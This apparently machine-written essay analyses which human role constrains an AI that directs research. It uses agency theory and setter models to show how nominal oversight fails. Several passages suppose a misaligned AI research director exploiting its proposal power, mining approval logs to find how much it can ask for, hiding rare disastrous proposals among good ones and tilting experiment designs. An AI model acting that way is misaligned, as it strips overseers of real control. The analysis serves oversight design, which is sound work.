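# Which human role actually constrains an AI that directs research: choosing, executing, interpreting or releasing

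## The research loop and the people in it

Scientific research runs in a loop. Someone poses a question, designs an experiment, carries it out and draws a conclusion from the result. That conclusion informs the choice of the next question, and it also reaches other people through a paper, a drug, a material or a piece of software. For most of the history of science, people did all of this. AI systems now do several of the steps, and some link them together, using the result of one experiment to choose the next without a scientist deciding.

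An AI research director is an AI system that decides, or in effect decides, which questions a research programme pursues and which experiments come next. People can still hold four roles in such a programme:

- The choosing role: setting the question and deciding which experiments go ahead.
- The execution role: carrying out the experiments, at the bench or on a computer.
- The interpretation role: judging what the results show and whether the evidence supports the claim.
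- The release role: deciding whether to publish the results and whether to put the products of the research to use.

Robin, a system from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse, shows how an AI can do most of the thinking that directs an experiment while people do the bench work. It looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a paper on automated experiment design, describes the order of work. Robin picked a laboratory assay after a literature search, generated candidate drugs and ranked them in a tournament with a language model as judge. A person then ran the wet-lab experiment. Finch, a component of Robin, analysed the raw data, taking a consensus over eight separate runs, and Robin proposed follow-up assays. Robin's eventual candidate was the drug ripasudil. *Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) reports that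 the system produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans, data analyses and data figures in the paper's main text.

### Directing research and analysing on request

An AI starts to direct research when its output determines what the laboratory does next. An AI that only analyses data on request leaves that decision to the person asking. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, gives the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as an example of such a system, for which people define the problem, select the training data and set the measure of success. A biologist who finds a predicted structure unhelpful can set it aside and ask about another protein.

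PoLARIS, a platform from North Carolina State University and Brown University, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter, using each measurement to adjust the next recipe. Scientists had already chosen the starting materials and the property to improve. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, a newspaper account of the work, distinguishes picking the next experiment within a set goal from picking the research topic. PoLARIS only picked experiments, within a research programme that people directed.

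A better ranking algorithm does not close that gap by itself. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that the experiment with the highest information gain may do little for an urgent mission, and that an analysis can measure a risk without deciding whether the institution should accept it. Someone has to be responsible for those judgements. The paper also notes that an agent that drafts a proposal raises a different governance question from one that reserves time on a facility. This distinction can blur in practice, because if scientists always run the experiment the AI ranks first, the AI is effectively making the decision. The scientists then keep what economists call formal authority, the official right to decide, while the AI holds real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

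### Why a single level hides the question

Much of the literature describes these arrangements with a number. King, whose group built the robot scientist Adam, proposes six levels:

- Level 0, no scientific autonomy: the AI does only the calculations, searches or transformations that people request.
- Level 1, task autonomy: it does one bounded task, and people define the task and interpret the result.
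- Level 2, workflow autonomy: it may propose hypotheses or experiments, but it needs substantial human selection, information transfer or approval.
- Level 3, closed-loop autonomy: it selects and executes experiments and updates a model, inside a question and a set of actions that people have specified.
- Level 4, research-programme autonomy: it forms subsidiary questions, runs the work and communicates conclusions, while people set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points.
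- Level 5, open-ended autonomy: it identifies important problems and produces knowledge without human intervention in the discovery process.

King carefully separates autonomy from capability, reliability and risk, and the scale is a sensible measure of how much people intervene, but it does not record what an intervention can achieve. Under Level 2, a scientist who can veto an experiment and a technician who copies files between machines both count, because the definition lists "approval" and "information transfer" as alternatives. Level 4 has the same problem with "review points", since a reviewer may be able to stop the programme or may only get a report from it.

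In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of laboratories where learned systems act on physical specimens, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prefer to describe a laboratory by a profile of who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who executes it, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. In a Level 3 laboratory, people choose the objective, and the system chooses and executes the experiments. The definition of Level 3 does not settle the fourth question, because the system analyses results and updates a model, which is not the same as deciding that a finding is true.

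Xu and colleagues also reject the ladder, and instead describe the decisions that people delegate as a graph of dependencies. In one laboratory, a scripted platform can prepare and measure every sample while people choose the experiments and interpret the results. In another, an optimisation algorithm can choose every experiment while a person does all the mixing. It makes little sense to ask which laboratory is more autonomous, but a person could stop the work at different points, by not choosing an experiment in the first and by refusing to mix the samples in the second.

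The published scales disagree in ways that support this. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey with five levels from L0 to L4, puts both The AI Scientist and Google's Co-Scientist at L2 because people still have to verify their output, even though the two systems differ in how much they execute. The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments, while Co-Scientist proposes and ranks biomedical hypotheses and leaves all the laboratory tests to others.

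Sources also disagree about A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic materials. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) places it at Level 5, "full autonomy", with a loop entirely independent of human supervision. King classes it as a self-driving laboratory, which by his definitions works within a defined experimental domain, so it would sit at about his Level 3. Xu and colleagues recount that a later reanalysis found four of A-Lab's 40 reported successes inconclusive. Accounts of Adam, the oldest case, differ too. King writes that it interpreted its own data, while *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists "human interpretation" for it.

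*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes another scale and says that the field has not converged on one. Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it, so an AI at the top level, which sets the scientific agenda, must also be able to manage the experiments and computations that the agenda requires. An AI that chose every question but left all the physical work to people might therefore score low, even though it would direct the research more completely than PoLARIS does.

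The choosing role covers the first two of the four questions, and execution and interpretation cover the other two. None of the questions covers release, which needs its own role because controlling the apparatus does not control what gets released. Xu and colleagues point out that in biology, a hazardous protocol can leave the laboratory as text without any robot executing it, and a physical interlock does not prevent that.

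In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) split organisational decisions into initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to implement), implementation, and monitoring (measuring performance and applying rewards). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They hypothesise that organisations whose managers do not bear the main financial consequences of their decisions survive partly by giving management and control to different people. An AI research director does not bear those consequences either, so the same principle applies fairly directly, and whoever proposes a decision should not also ratify it.

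Fama and Jensen's theory fits imperfectly in one respect. They group initiation with implementation because organisations typically give both to the same agents. With Robin, the AI initiated and people implemented, and their theory does not cover how much control implementers gain from being able to stop work.

In human-factors engineering, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so describing the automation of a cockpit or a laboratory takes four settings, one for each stage, rather than a single overall level.

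### Who held each role in recent systems

Five systems from 2025 and 2026 show how much the division varies. For Robin and Co-Scientist, Dnews' *Γιατί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη δεν μπορεί να κάνει καλή επιστήμη* says people set the initial questions, evaluate hypotheses and correct possible misreadings of the results. This can be true even if, as claimed, Robin produced every analysis in its paper, because people can reject an analysis they didn't produce. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes the fifth system, a yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. In the release column, "human authors" means only that people signed the published work.

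| System | Choosing | Execution | Interpretation | Release | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin (2025) | People set the question; AI picked assays and candidates | People | AI analysed raw data; people checked | Human authors | Ghareeb and Chang; Dnews |
| AI Scientist-v2 (2025) | People gave a topic; AI chose ideas and experiments | AI, in code | AI reviewer, then human workshop reviewers | Workshop reviewers | *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* |
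| Co-Scientist (2026) | People set the goal and helped to rank; AI proposed hypotheses | People | People, from laboratory tests | Human authors | *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*; Dnews |
| PoLARIS (2026) | People set materials and target; AI chose recipes | Machines | AI read each measurement; researchers made the claim | Human authors | Asharq Al-Awsat |
| Chalmers yeast system (2026) | People set limits and picked five amino acids; AI designed experiments | Robots, with some human handling | AI analysed; researchers made the claim | Human authors | The Brighter Side of News |

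People set the top-level goal in all five. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) found that people had also selected the problems in the celebrated discoveries it reviewed, and had run the physical experiments. PoLARIS and the Chalmers laboratory show that machines can do the physical work while people still set the goal.

Naming a person in a role is weak evidence that they have power over the research. Before a conference in April 2025, reviewers accepted three of four papers that "Carl", a system from the company Autoscience Institute, had produced with varying amounts of human input. The review was double-blind, and Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that the reviewers did not know an AI had written the papers. They could have rejected every paper, but not because of who or what had chosen the experiments.

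### Why it matters who holds them

An AI is aligned, in the usual sense, when its aims match what people intend. An AI research director might favour experiments that serve an aim nobody intended. If no person can stop it, preventing harm depends entirely on its alignment. If a scientist in one of the four roles can recognise and refuse a harmful proposal, harm requires both a bad aim in the AI and a missed refusal by the scientist. A role that actually constrains the AI could therefore let people use one that they have aligned less thoroughly. That benefit disappears if the role exists only on paper, and an organisation that relaxed its standards because of such a role would be worse off than one that knew it had no check.

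*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the clearest design built on this division, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories. Both attach probabilities to their outputs. The design keeps intelligence but leaves out two other things that make an agent under the paper's definition, goals of its own and affordances (the range of actions open to it).

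Such a system can still plan research. It holds a probability distribution over competing theories and looks for experiments likely to narrow that distribution. In standard notation, with T the theories, D the data so far and Y the unknown outcome of experiment e, the expected information gain is

IG(e) = H(T | D) − E[H(T | D, Y, e)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E is the average over possible outcomes. If two theories are equally likely and an experiment will cleanly tell them apart, the gain is one bit. If both theories predict the same outcome, it is zero. Bengio and colleagues would train a network to estimate this gain on synthetic cases: sample a candidate experiment, sample a relevant theory, then sample the outcome that the theory implies. A generator then draws experiments with a probability that rises with the estimated gain, and a guardrail screens out dangerous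 or unethical ones. People perform or simulate the experiments, and the new data go back in.

The Scientist AI would take over much of the choosing and interpreting, while people would execute the research and decide what to do with the answers. The proposal is still a research plan, with no laboratory record. It acknowledges that even a pure question-answerer affects the world indirectly, because people act on its answers. A prediction can also help make itself true, and when any of several predictions would come true if announced, choosing which one to announce influences what happens.

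Bengio and colleagues address this by restricting the AI itself, without giving the people in the loop any new powers. The AI's training objective does not depend on anything that happens in the world, it keeps no memory from one query to the next, and users can ask it for predictions on the assumption that nobody will ever read them.

They also describe how a user could undo the design by asking the system what to do to achieve some goal, doing it, reporting what happened, and asking again. The human holds the entire execution role in that procedure, but the human and the system together still form an agent. The difference from the intended use is whether the person ever declines a step. The design tries to do without goals of the AI's own, but it still depends heavily on the AI answering honestly, because people who execute and decide on the basis of false answers will refuse the wrong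 things.

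## What makes a role a real constraint

A person in one of the four roles constrains an AI research director only if the research would go differently without them. The replacement test checks this by comparing the outcome with the person in the role to the outcome with automatic approval. Suppose a scientist approves the experiments an AI proposes, and her laboratory replaces her with a script that always returns "approved". If the same experiments run and produce the same results, her role was nominal. If the script approves harmful or useless experiments that she would have stopped, she was a real constraint, and the difference in outcomes measures how much her role was worth.

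The comparison has to cover proposals the AI might plausibly make, as well as those it has already made. A scientist who approved fifty harmless proposals did what the script would have done, but she might have refused a harmful fifty-first. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in running AI systems, defines a "human on the loop" as someone outside a process that reaches decisions by default, who could intervene to prevent, modify or override them. A supervisor who has a working stop button but doesn't know when to press it meets that definition and still fails the replacement test.

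Some definitions, like King's levels of autonomy, count human presence regardless of what it achieves. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call an AI a "co-scientist" as long as people keep at least one of four research tasks, even if that is only physically carrying out the experiments. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look supervised but where the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently, and it recommends explicit tests of reviewing power. A laboratory could run such a test by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and counting how many flawed ones the reviewer stops, since a script that approves every proposal would stop none.

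### Formal and real authority

The theory behind the test comes from the economics of organisations. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) argue that people with the right to decide so often approve whatever their subordinates propose because the subordinates know more. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he is much better informed and his aims are not too far from hers.

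In their model, a principal with formal authority and an agent who works for her look for a project. They have at least three candidates, which look alike at the start, and they can carry out one or none. Each project gives the principal a profit and the agent a private benefit, such as an easier job or a better career. Doing nothing gives both zero. For each of them, at least one project is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing.

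Both try to learn the payoffs. The principal learns all of them with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, while the agent learns all of them with probability e. Either can raise the probability by putting in more effort. An informed agent proposes the project he likes best, and the principal then decides:

- If she has learned the payoffs, she picks her own favourite project, which is worth B to her.
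- If only the agent has learned them, she approves his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average.
- If neither has learned them, they do nothing.

Her expected payoff is therefore

u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is her cost of learning. The symbol α, which Aghion and Tirole call the congruence parameter, lies above 0 and goes up to 1. At α = 1, the agent's favourite is as good for the principal as her own.

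An uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal because her other options are worse. Approving gets her αB on average, while refusing gets her zero and choosing a different project herself risks a disaster. The agent therefore has real authority even though she keeps formal authority. Urging her to take her responsibilities more seriously would not help unless it led her to learn more.

When an AI directs research, the person who approves experiments is the principal and the AI is the agent. The AI's "private benefit" is how well a project serves whatever objective the AI actually pursues. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI advice in companies, where a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

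### A person who can examine one proposal in twenty

Suppose the AI always has a proposal, so e = 1, and the person has time to examine one in twenty, so E = 0.05. The AI then decides 95% of cases. The person's payoff, before subtracting the effort of learning, is 0.05B + 0.95αB. This is 0.905B when α = 0.9, close to the maximum of B, but 0.24B when α = 0.2.

In the replacement test, an automatic yes would yield αB, so the person adds the remaining E(1 − α)B. That is 0.005B when α = 0.9 and 0.04B when α = 0.2. In both cases the AI's aims determine nearly all of the result, despite the person's formal right to refuse.

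The principal also chooses how much to learn. Aghion and Tirole's condition for her best choice is (1 − αe)B = g′(E), which means that she keeps learning until the cost of a little more attention equals the gain from it. That gain shrinks as the agent becomes more capable (higher e) or more congruent (higher α), so she checks a good agent less. This is sensible if she has α right. Suppose she doesn't, with e = 1 and a learning cost of B·E², chosen arbitrarily to keep the arithmetic simple. If she believes that α = 0.9, she will examine 5% of proposals. If α is really 0.2, she should examine 40%, which would give her 0.36B after costs, while examining only 5% gives her about 0.24B.

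Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar result with a different arrangement. In their model, the principal owns an AI that learns the payoffs with probability E at no extra cost, and the agent is a human employee who decides how hard to look. With a quadratic cost, the employee's chance of being informed is 1 − E if the AI has the final decision and 1 − βE if the employee has it, where β measures how well the principal's favourite project suits the employee. If both E and β are 0.9, those chances are 10% and 19%. Employees look harder when they have the final decision, but in this example they would still be uninformed about four times in five. Athey and colleagues find that an organisation can do better with a less reliable AI, because its employees then keep looking. This is theory without data, and it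 assumes that people adjust their effort rationally.

### When approving unread stops making sense

All of this depends on α being positive, because approving unread makes sense only while the AI's favourite project has a positive average value to the principal. In *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, Orzach and Quist (2024) explicitly assume, in a related model, that an idea has positive expected value, so either party would approve it if they knew nothing more.

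If α = −0.1, the person who examines one proposal in twenty and approves the rest unread gets 0.05B − 0.095B, a loss of 0.045B. She should refuse everything she hasn't examined, which stops all the research except the few projects she understands. Her organisation must then pay for far more examination or give up most of the speed it wanted from the AI.

Rare disasters make this worse, because α is an average. Suppose 99 of every 100 proposals are worth 0.9B each and the hundredth does 50B of damage. The average is still positive, at 0.391B, so a principal who cares only about the average should approve proposals without reading them. The average turns negative only once the damage passes about 89B. If she examines one proposal in twenty at random, she will miss 95% of the disasters. An AI whose proposals are nearly all good could therefore keep its real authority while occasionally proposing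 something terrible.

Orzach and Quist's model fits this case better than Aghion and Tirole's, because their principal examines one finished idea and accepts or rejects it, with no better project of her own to replace it. The gain from her veto is the probability that she examines the idea multiplied by the average loss an informed refusal would avoid. If one proposal in a hundred would cause damage of 50B, that average loss is 0.5B per proposal, and a person who examines one proposal in twenty avoids 0.025B of it.

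Aghion and Tirole offer a partial solution in a footnote. If the agent's information is "hard", meaning that the principal can verify it without effort or expense once the agent shares it, she can refuse to approve any project until he gives her evidence that rules out the harmful one. She doesn't need to know which project is best. For AI-directed research, this would mean demanding proof of safety that people can check, rather than accepting a persuasive summary.

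### How people with formal authority lose control

Aghion and Tirole identify several things that move real authority to the agent while the principal keeps the right to decide:

- Overload: a principal with many subordinates has less attention for each. Someone with time to examine one proposal properly, and twenty AI agents submitting one each, is back at E = 0.05.
- Urgency: when delay is expensive, the principal makes a cursory check or none. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an agent with a proposal she would dislike might hold it back until late, so a late proposal may deserve more scrutiny.
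- Reputation: a principal may want a name for intervening only in important matters, so that subordinates keep showing initiative. She then lets through smaller things that she knows she would have done differently.
- Performance measurement: good measures let the principal reward the agent for results. He proposes better projects, and she checks him less.
- Several superiors: if five people share the benefit of a project equally, each has a fifth of the reason to examine it. An agent may also play superiors off against each other, although giving each of them a veto can make refusal more likely.

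In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a boss can benefit from losing some control, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled will work less hard to find projects. They even conclude that the best-run firm keeps its managers somewhat overloaded so that they leave their subordinates alone. This argument applies poorly to an AI. If the system produces proposals just as readily whether or not people overrule it, closer checking takes only people's time, and the main reason for leaving an agent alone disappears.

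Their example of thesis examiners shows that timing alone can stop a role from being a real constraint. External members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the finished document arrives usually have to accept it. They have the formal right to fail it and may be competent to judge it, but by then they don't have time to investigate.

### Four conditions for a binding role

Judging by the model, a person needs four things for her role to bind an AI research director. The first two come from the principal's probability of learning and her right to overrule the agent. The other two come from assumptions in the basic model that favour her, namely that she decides before the project starts and that she loses nothing by doing nothing.

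1. Information: the person can tell a bad proposal or result from a good one.
2. Power: the person's decision actually changes or stops the work.
3. Timing: the person can act before the irreversible step.
4. A tolerable fallback: what happens after a refusal is not so bad that the person will approve almost anything to avoid it.

A person without information can change the outcome only by luck. Someone who refused one proposal in ten at random would not be approving everything automatically, but would stop good and bad experiments alike. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) count an approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. They add that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people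 and AI, so providing more text is not enough by itself to make an approval substantive. How much people can read and understand in practice is a separate empirical question.

Someone can have an impressive title and still lack power. Zheng and colleagues note that a "critic" in a multi-agent research system may find a problem without the authority to stop the workflow. Similarly, an expert who spots a dangerous experiment but can only write a comment about it has information but no power to stop the experiment.

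Aghion and Tirole's variant in which the agent starts work without prior approval shows why timing matters. The principal can stop a project afterwards only by incurring a reversal cost. If that cost is 4, she steps in when switching to the right project would gain her 10, but lets the wrong project continue when switching would gain her 1. As reversal becomes more expensive, she tolerates larger mistakes. When reversal is impossible, as with a hazardous protocol that the AI has already published, she cannot undo the mistake, however large it is.

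Some developers of software agents already place their checks with this in mind. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of loops, which are written specifications that coding agents follow repeatedly without step-by-step prompts. It found human approval in 36% of them, concentrated where actions were destructive, financial, external or in live production. It also cites evidence that users trust plausible-looking plans too readily, and recommends putting the human checkpoint on the irreversible step. This is harder in research, where people may not know in advance which experiment is irreversible.

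Even a fully informed person is a weaker constraint when the fallback is bad. Suppose that refusing a project leaves her 0.3B worse off, because the laboratory stands idle or a grant lapses. She will then knowingly approve a project that leaves her 0.2B worse off. Refusal is much easier when it leads to another attempt. Orzach and Quist recount that Steve Jobs, while running Apple, once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one.

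The fallback includes the person's own position. Fox Rothschild's *effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of a European Data Protection Supervisor report, includes the condition that operators can act independently without fear of repercussions. If halting the AI would damage a junior scientist's career, her fallback is worse than her laboratory's, and hers matters because she makes the decision.

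### Comparison with effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, approach the problem from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person is effective in it if and only if she has:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
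- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation, including what action would reduce the risk;
- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and follow through with it;
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

Epistemic access is close to the information condition, and causal power is close to the power condition. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. They don't treat timing as a separate condition, but they note that time pressure can undermine both knowledge and causal power, such as when the option to override appears for only a split second.

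The standard from Sterz and colleagues and the replacement test differ most on the fallback. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as stopping an entire production line for no reason. By this standard, a scientist who could halt the AI only by losing a year's funding still has causal power. Under the replacement test, if she would never give up the funding, the outcome is the same as with the script. Their standard is better for judging whether someone had a choice, and the replacement test for judging whether anyone can rely on her to use it.

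The four conditions leave out self-control and fitting intentions because these concern the person rather than the role. Both still matter, so a role that meets all four conditions can constrain the AI but is not guaranteed to. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, and a hiring manager who must guard against unfairness while also being responsible for inviting only the best candidates. A scientist who checks an AI's finding and will be an author on the paper has a conflict similar to the hiring manager's. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the Sterz definition, argues that motivating and satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely.

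Sterz and colleagues also connect effectiveness to blame. On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. A person in a nominal role often lacks at least one of these, so an organisation that names her as the responsible human may be blaming her for things she could not have prevented.

They compare their conditions with Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the version that the European Parliament approved in March 2024. The article requires that overseers of high-risk systems can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They find that the article covers knowledge and power reasonably well but hardly addresses intentions. Stopping the system must bring it to a halt "in a safe state", which partly provides a tolerable fallback, but that requirement concerns the machine and not the consequences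 for a person who refuses.

### Is it a failure to approve good proposals?

A defender of light supervision can reply that approving a good proposal is not a failure of control. With α = 0.9, the principal gets 90.5% of the most she could hope for while spending very little time. This is why people delegate, and a manager who insisted on examining everything would be wasting her time.

This is right about the manager, but the good result comes from the AI's aims, and she contributes only 0.005B of it, so her approval gives her organisation no reason to accept a less thoroughly aligned AI. If α falls to 0.2 and she keeps approving at the same rate, she gets 0.24B. The replacement test does not penalise agreement, so someone who examines every proposal from a good AI and approves them all passes it if she would have refused bad ones.

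A better version of the objection is that a person who never refuses may still be in control, because the AI proposes only what she would accept. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone counting how often bosses overrule agents must correct for this self-censorship. The replacement test must also correct for it, by giving the AI time to discover that a script has replaced her and to change its proposals.

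In the basic model, the threat of refusal does not deter the agent from proposing his own favourite. If the principal catches him, she carries out hers instead, and he is no worse off than if he had proposed hers. Deterrence needs a further penalty, such as withdrawing the AI from the programme, and that penalty must leave the AI worse off by its own objective. The less often the person checks, the larger the penalty must be. Suppose the AI's favourite is worth b to it and the person's favourite is worth 0.2b. If she examines one proposal in twenty, the penalty must be at least 15.2b before the AI does better by proposing what she wants. If she examines half of them, 0.8b is enough.

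## Choosing the experiments

When a laboratory says that a scientist chooses the experiments in an AI-directed programme, it may mean any of four things:

- Setting the goal: she says what the research is for, such as finding a treatment for a disease. This changes what counts as success but leaves open how to get there.
- Writing the list: she decides which experiments anyone considers. An experiment that isn't on the list can't happen.
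- Picking from the AI's list: she gets the best experiment the AI wrote down, which may not be a very good one.
- Vetoing single proposals: she swaps a proposal for the fallback. This protects her only from things worse than the fallback.

Different parties often hold these powers. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes a Google system in which a scientist sets the goal and the system writes the list, using default criteria of plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. Unless the scientist changes those defaults, Co-Scientist's developers have decided what counts as a good entry.

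### The advantage of making the proposal

The standard model of this advantage comes from school budgets. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local referendums in which an official proposes a level of spending and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback that the law fixes in advance, such as zero or last year's amount. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want, so he proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback.

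The same logic applies to one approver and an AI. We can place research programmes on a line by how risky they are. The approver's ideal is 0, the AI's ideal is +10, and the fallback if she refuses is −4, a programme more timid than she would like. She cares only about the distance from 0 and, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, approves when indifferent. She will therefore accept anything from −4 to +4, and the AI proposes +4. That is as far from her ideal as the fallback, so she gains nothing over refusing, although both would have preferred a programme at 0 to the fallback.

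Now suppose that rival laboratories make progress, which makes standing still a worse option and moves the fallback to −8. She will accept anything up to +8, so the AI proposes +8. An automatic yes would give the AI its ideal of +10. By the replacement test, her veto therefore moves the outcome by only 2, down from 6 in the first case, even though the veto itself hasn't changed. Once the fallback reaches −10, her veto no longer affects the outcome.

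If she can amend proposals, the result is 0 in all these cases, because she rewrites the AI's proposal to match her ideal. Romer and Rosenthal attribute the official's power to "barriers to entry" in formulating alternatives, and the right to amend removes those barriers.

A person who picks experiments from a list the AI wrote may have no more control than one who can only veto a proposal. Suppose her ideal is 0 and the fallback is −4. An AI that knows her preferences can offer +4, +7 and +10. She picks +4, which is also where a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal would have left her.

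Oregon provides some evidence that the fallback matters this much. Before 1987, when voters there rejected a school district's levy, the district often got little or no money from it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

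Romer and Rosenthal also reach the odd conclusion that voters can be better off when the official may raise some tax without asking them, because the official can then no longer threaten them with a budget of zero. A laboratory could copy this by keeping a modest set of approved experiments that continue whatever the scientist refuses. The AI would have a little more freedom but less leverage over her, because her refusal would no longer leave the laboratory idle. Nobody seems to have tested this with an AI.

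The model is very simple. Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Two of its assumptions matter especially here.

*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) drops the assumption that the proposer knows what the approver will accept, and lets the proposer offer a menu. An unsure proposer risks a veto by asking for too much, and often does best by letting the approver choose freely, which gives her exactly what she wants. This is encouraging for a scientist working with a new AI, but less so for one whose AI has a log of every proposal she has accepted or refused, since it could use the log to estimate fairly precisely how much it can ask for before she refuses.

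It also assumes a single vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who can keep making proposals, tailoring each one to the result of the last vote. If the available policies are varied enough, the proposer gets its favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was, even though the voters anticipate the later proposals. This strategy works against a review committee that decides by majority, because the proposer can win over a different majority each time. It fails against a person with a sole veto, who can reject any change that leaves her worse off. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) shows that the proposer can gain still more if it also designs the test that the approver relies on.

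### How a design can settle the result

An experiment's design can decide its conclusion even if everyone behaves honestly afterwards. Suppose two drugs work equally well at their best doses, and a company compares its own drug at its best dose with the other at three quarters of its best dose. If the lower dose works less well, the company's drug will look better. The company can still assign patients randomly, keep doctors from knowing who got which drug, and analyze the data correctly, so a reviewer who checks only those things will find no error.

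Trials of antipsychotic drugs suggest that this happens. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviews 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics directly with one another, 33 of them sponsored by drug companies. Two physicians read the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, with the drugs' names and doses masked, and rated which drug came out ahead. The sponsor's drug did in 27 of the 30 (90%), and in 19 of the 21 that were peer-reviewed publications. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

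Two of the study's authors, who knew the sponsors, looked through the full reports for choices that could have tilted the results:

- Dose: competitors' trials consistently gave risperidone at higher doses than its own manufacturer did. Some allowed 12 mg a day, although evidence from the mid-1990s put the best range at 4 to 8 mg, with more side effects and no extra benefit above that. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg.
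- Speed: some drugs need a gradual increase in dose. In a short trial, such a drug can look weaker than one that patients can take at full strength from the start.
- Patients: the reports seldom said whether a trial had excluded people whom the older drug had already failed to help. Including them would put the older drug at a disadvantage.
- Statistics: some trials counted a drug as "not inferior" if it achieved just over 60% of the other drug's effect.

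It is unclear how much of the 90% came from design. Companies may have left some unfavourable trials unpublished. Besides design, Heres and colleagues blame selective reporting and slanted wording, which come after the experiment, and a rating based on abstracts can't separate these from design. They call their analysis speculative and say that most of the problems were subtle and not deliberate attempts to mislead. They also found that sponsored trials were often better run than independent ones, with proper central randomisation and regular audits, which makes the result more worrying for anyone relying on good execution to catch a bad design.

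An AI research director makes the same kinds of choices whenever it plans an experiment. If its training rewarded confirmed hypotheses, it could drift towards comparisons likely to support its favoured hypothesis, without intending to deceive anyone. A person who only sets the goal would never see this, and one who vetoes proposals would see it only if the protocol stated the doses and she knew enough pharmacology to object.

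Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competitor to propose the dose range for its own drug, or letting a regulator look at the protocol before the trial begins. The first suggestion is a limited version of the right to amend, since it gives part of the design to someone with the opposite interest.

### Who chose what in the Chalmers yeast study

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to trace how the Chalmers yeast laboratory narrowed a long list of hypotheses. Its system searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns and linked them to measurements of amino acids inside the cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids, such as that cells with less arginine resist caffeine better. The laboratory then investigated five amino acids: glutamate, arginine, proline, glutamine and lysine.

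The Brighter Side of News says that the researchers selected these hypotheses. The study itself says something different. It doesn't name who narrowed 16 amino acids to five, but it says that for each amino acid the framework took the hypothesis with the highest weight, meaning the strongest statistical association. It adds that people need to contribute no intellectual input beyond defining the framework's scope and limitations. (Arginine and glutamate each appear twice among the tested hypotheses, so the rule was probably a little looser than one per amino acid.)

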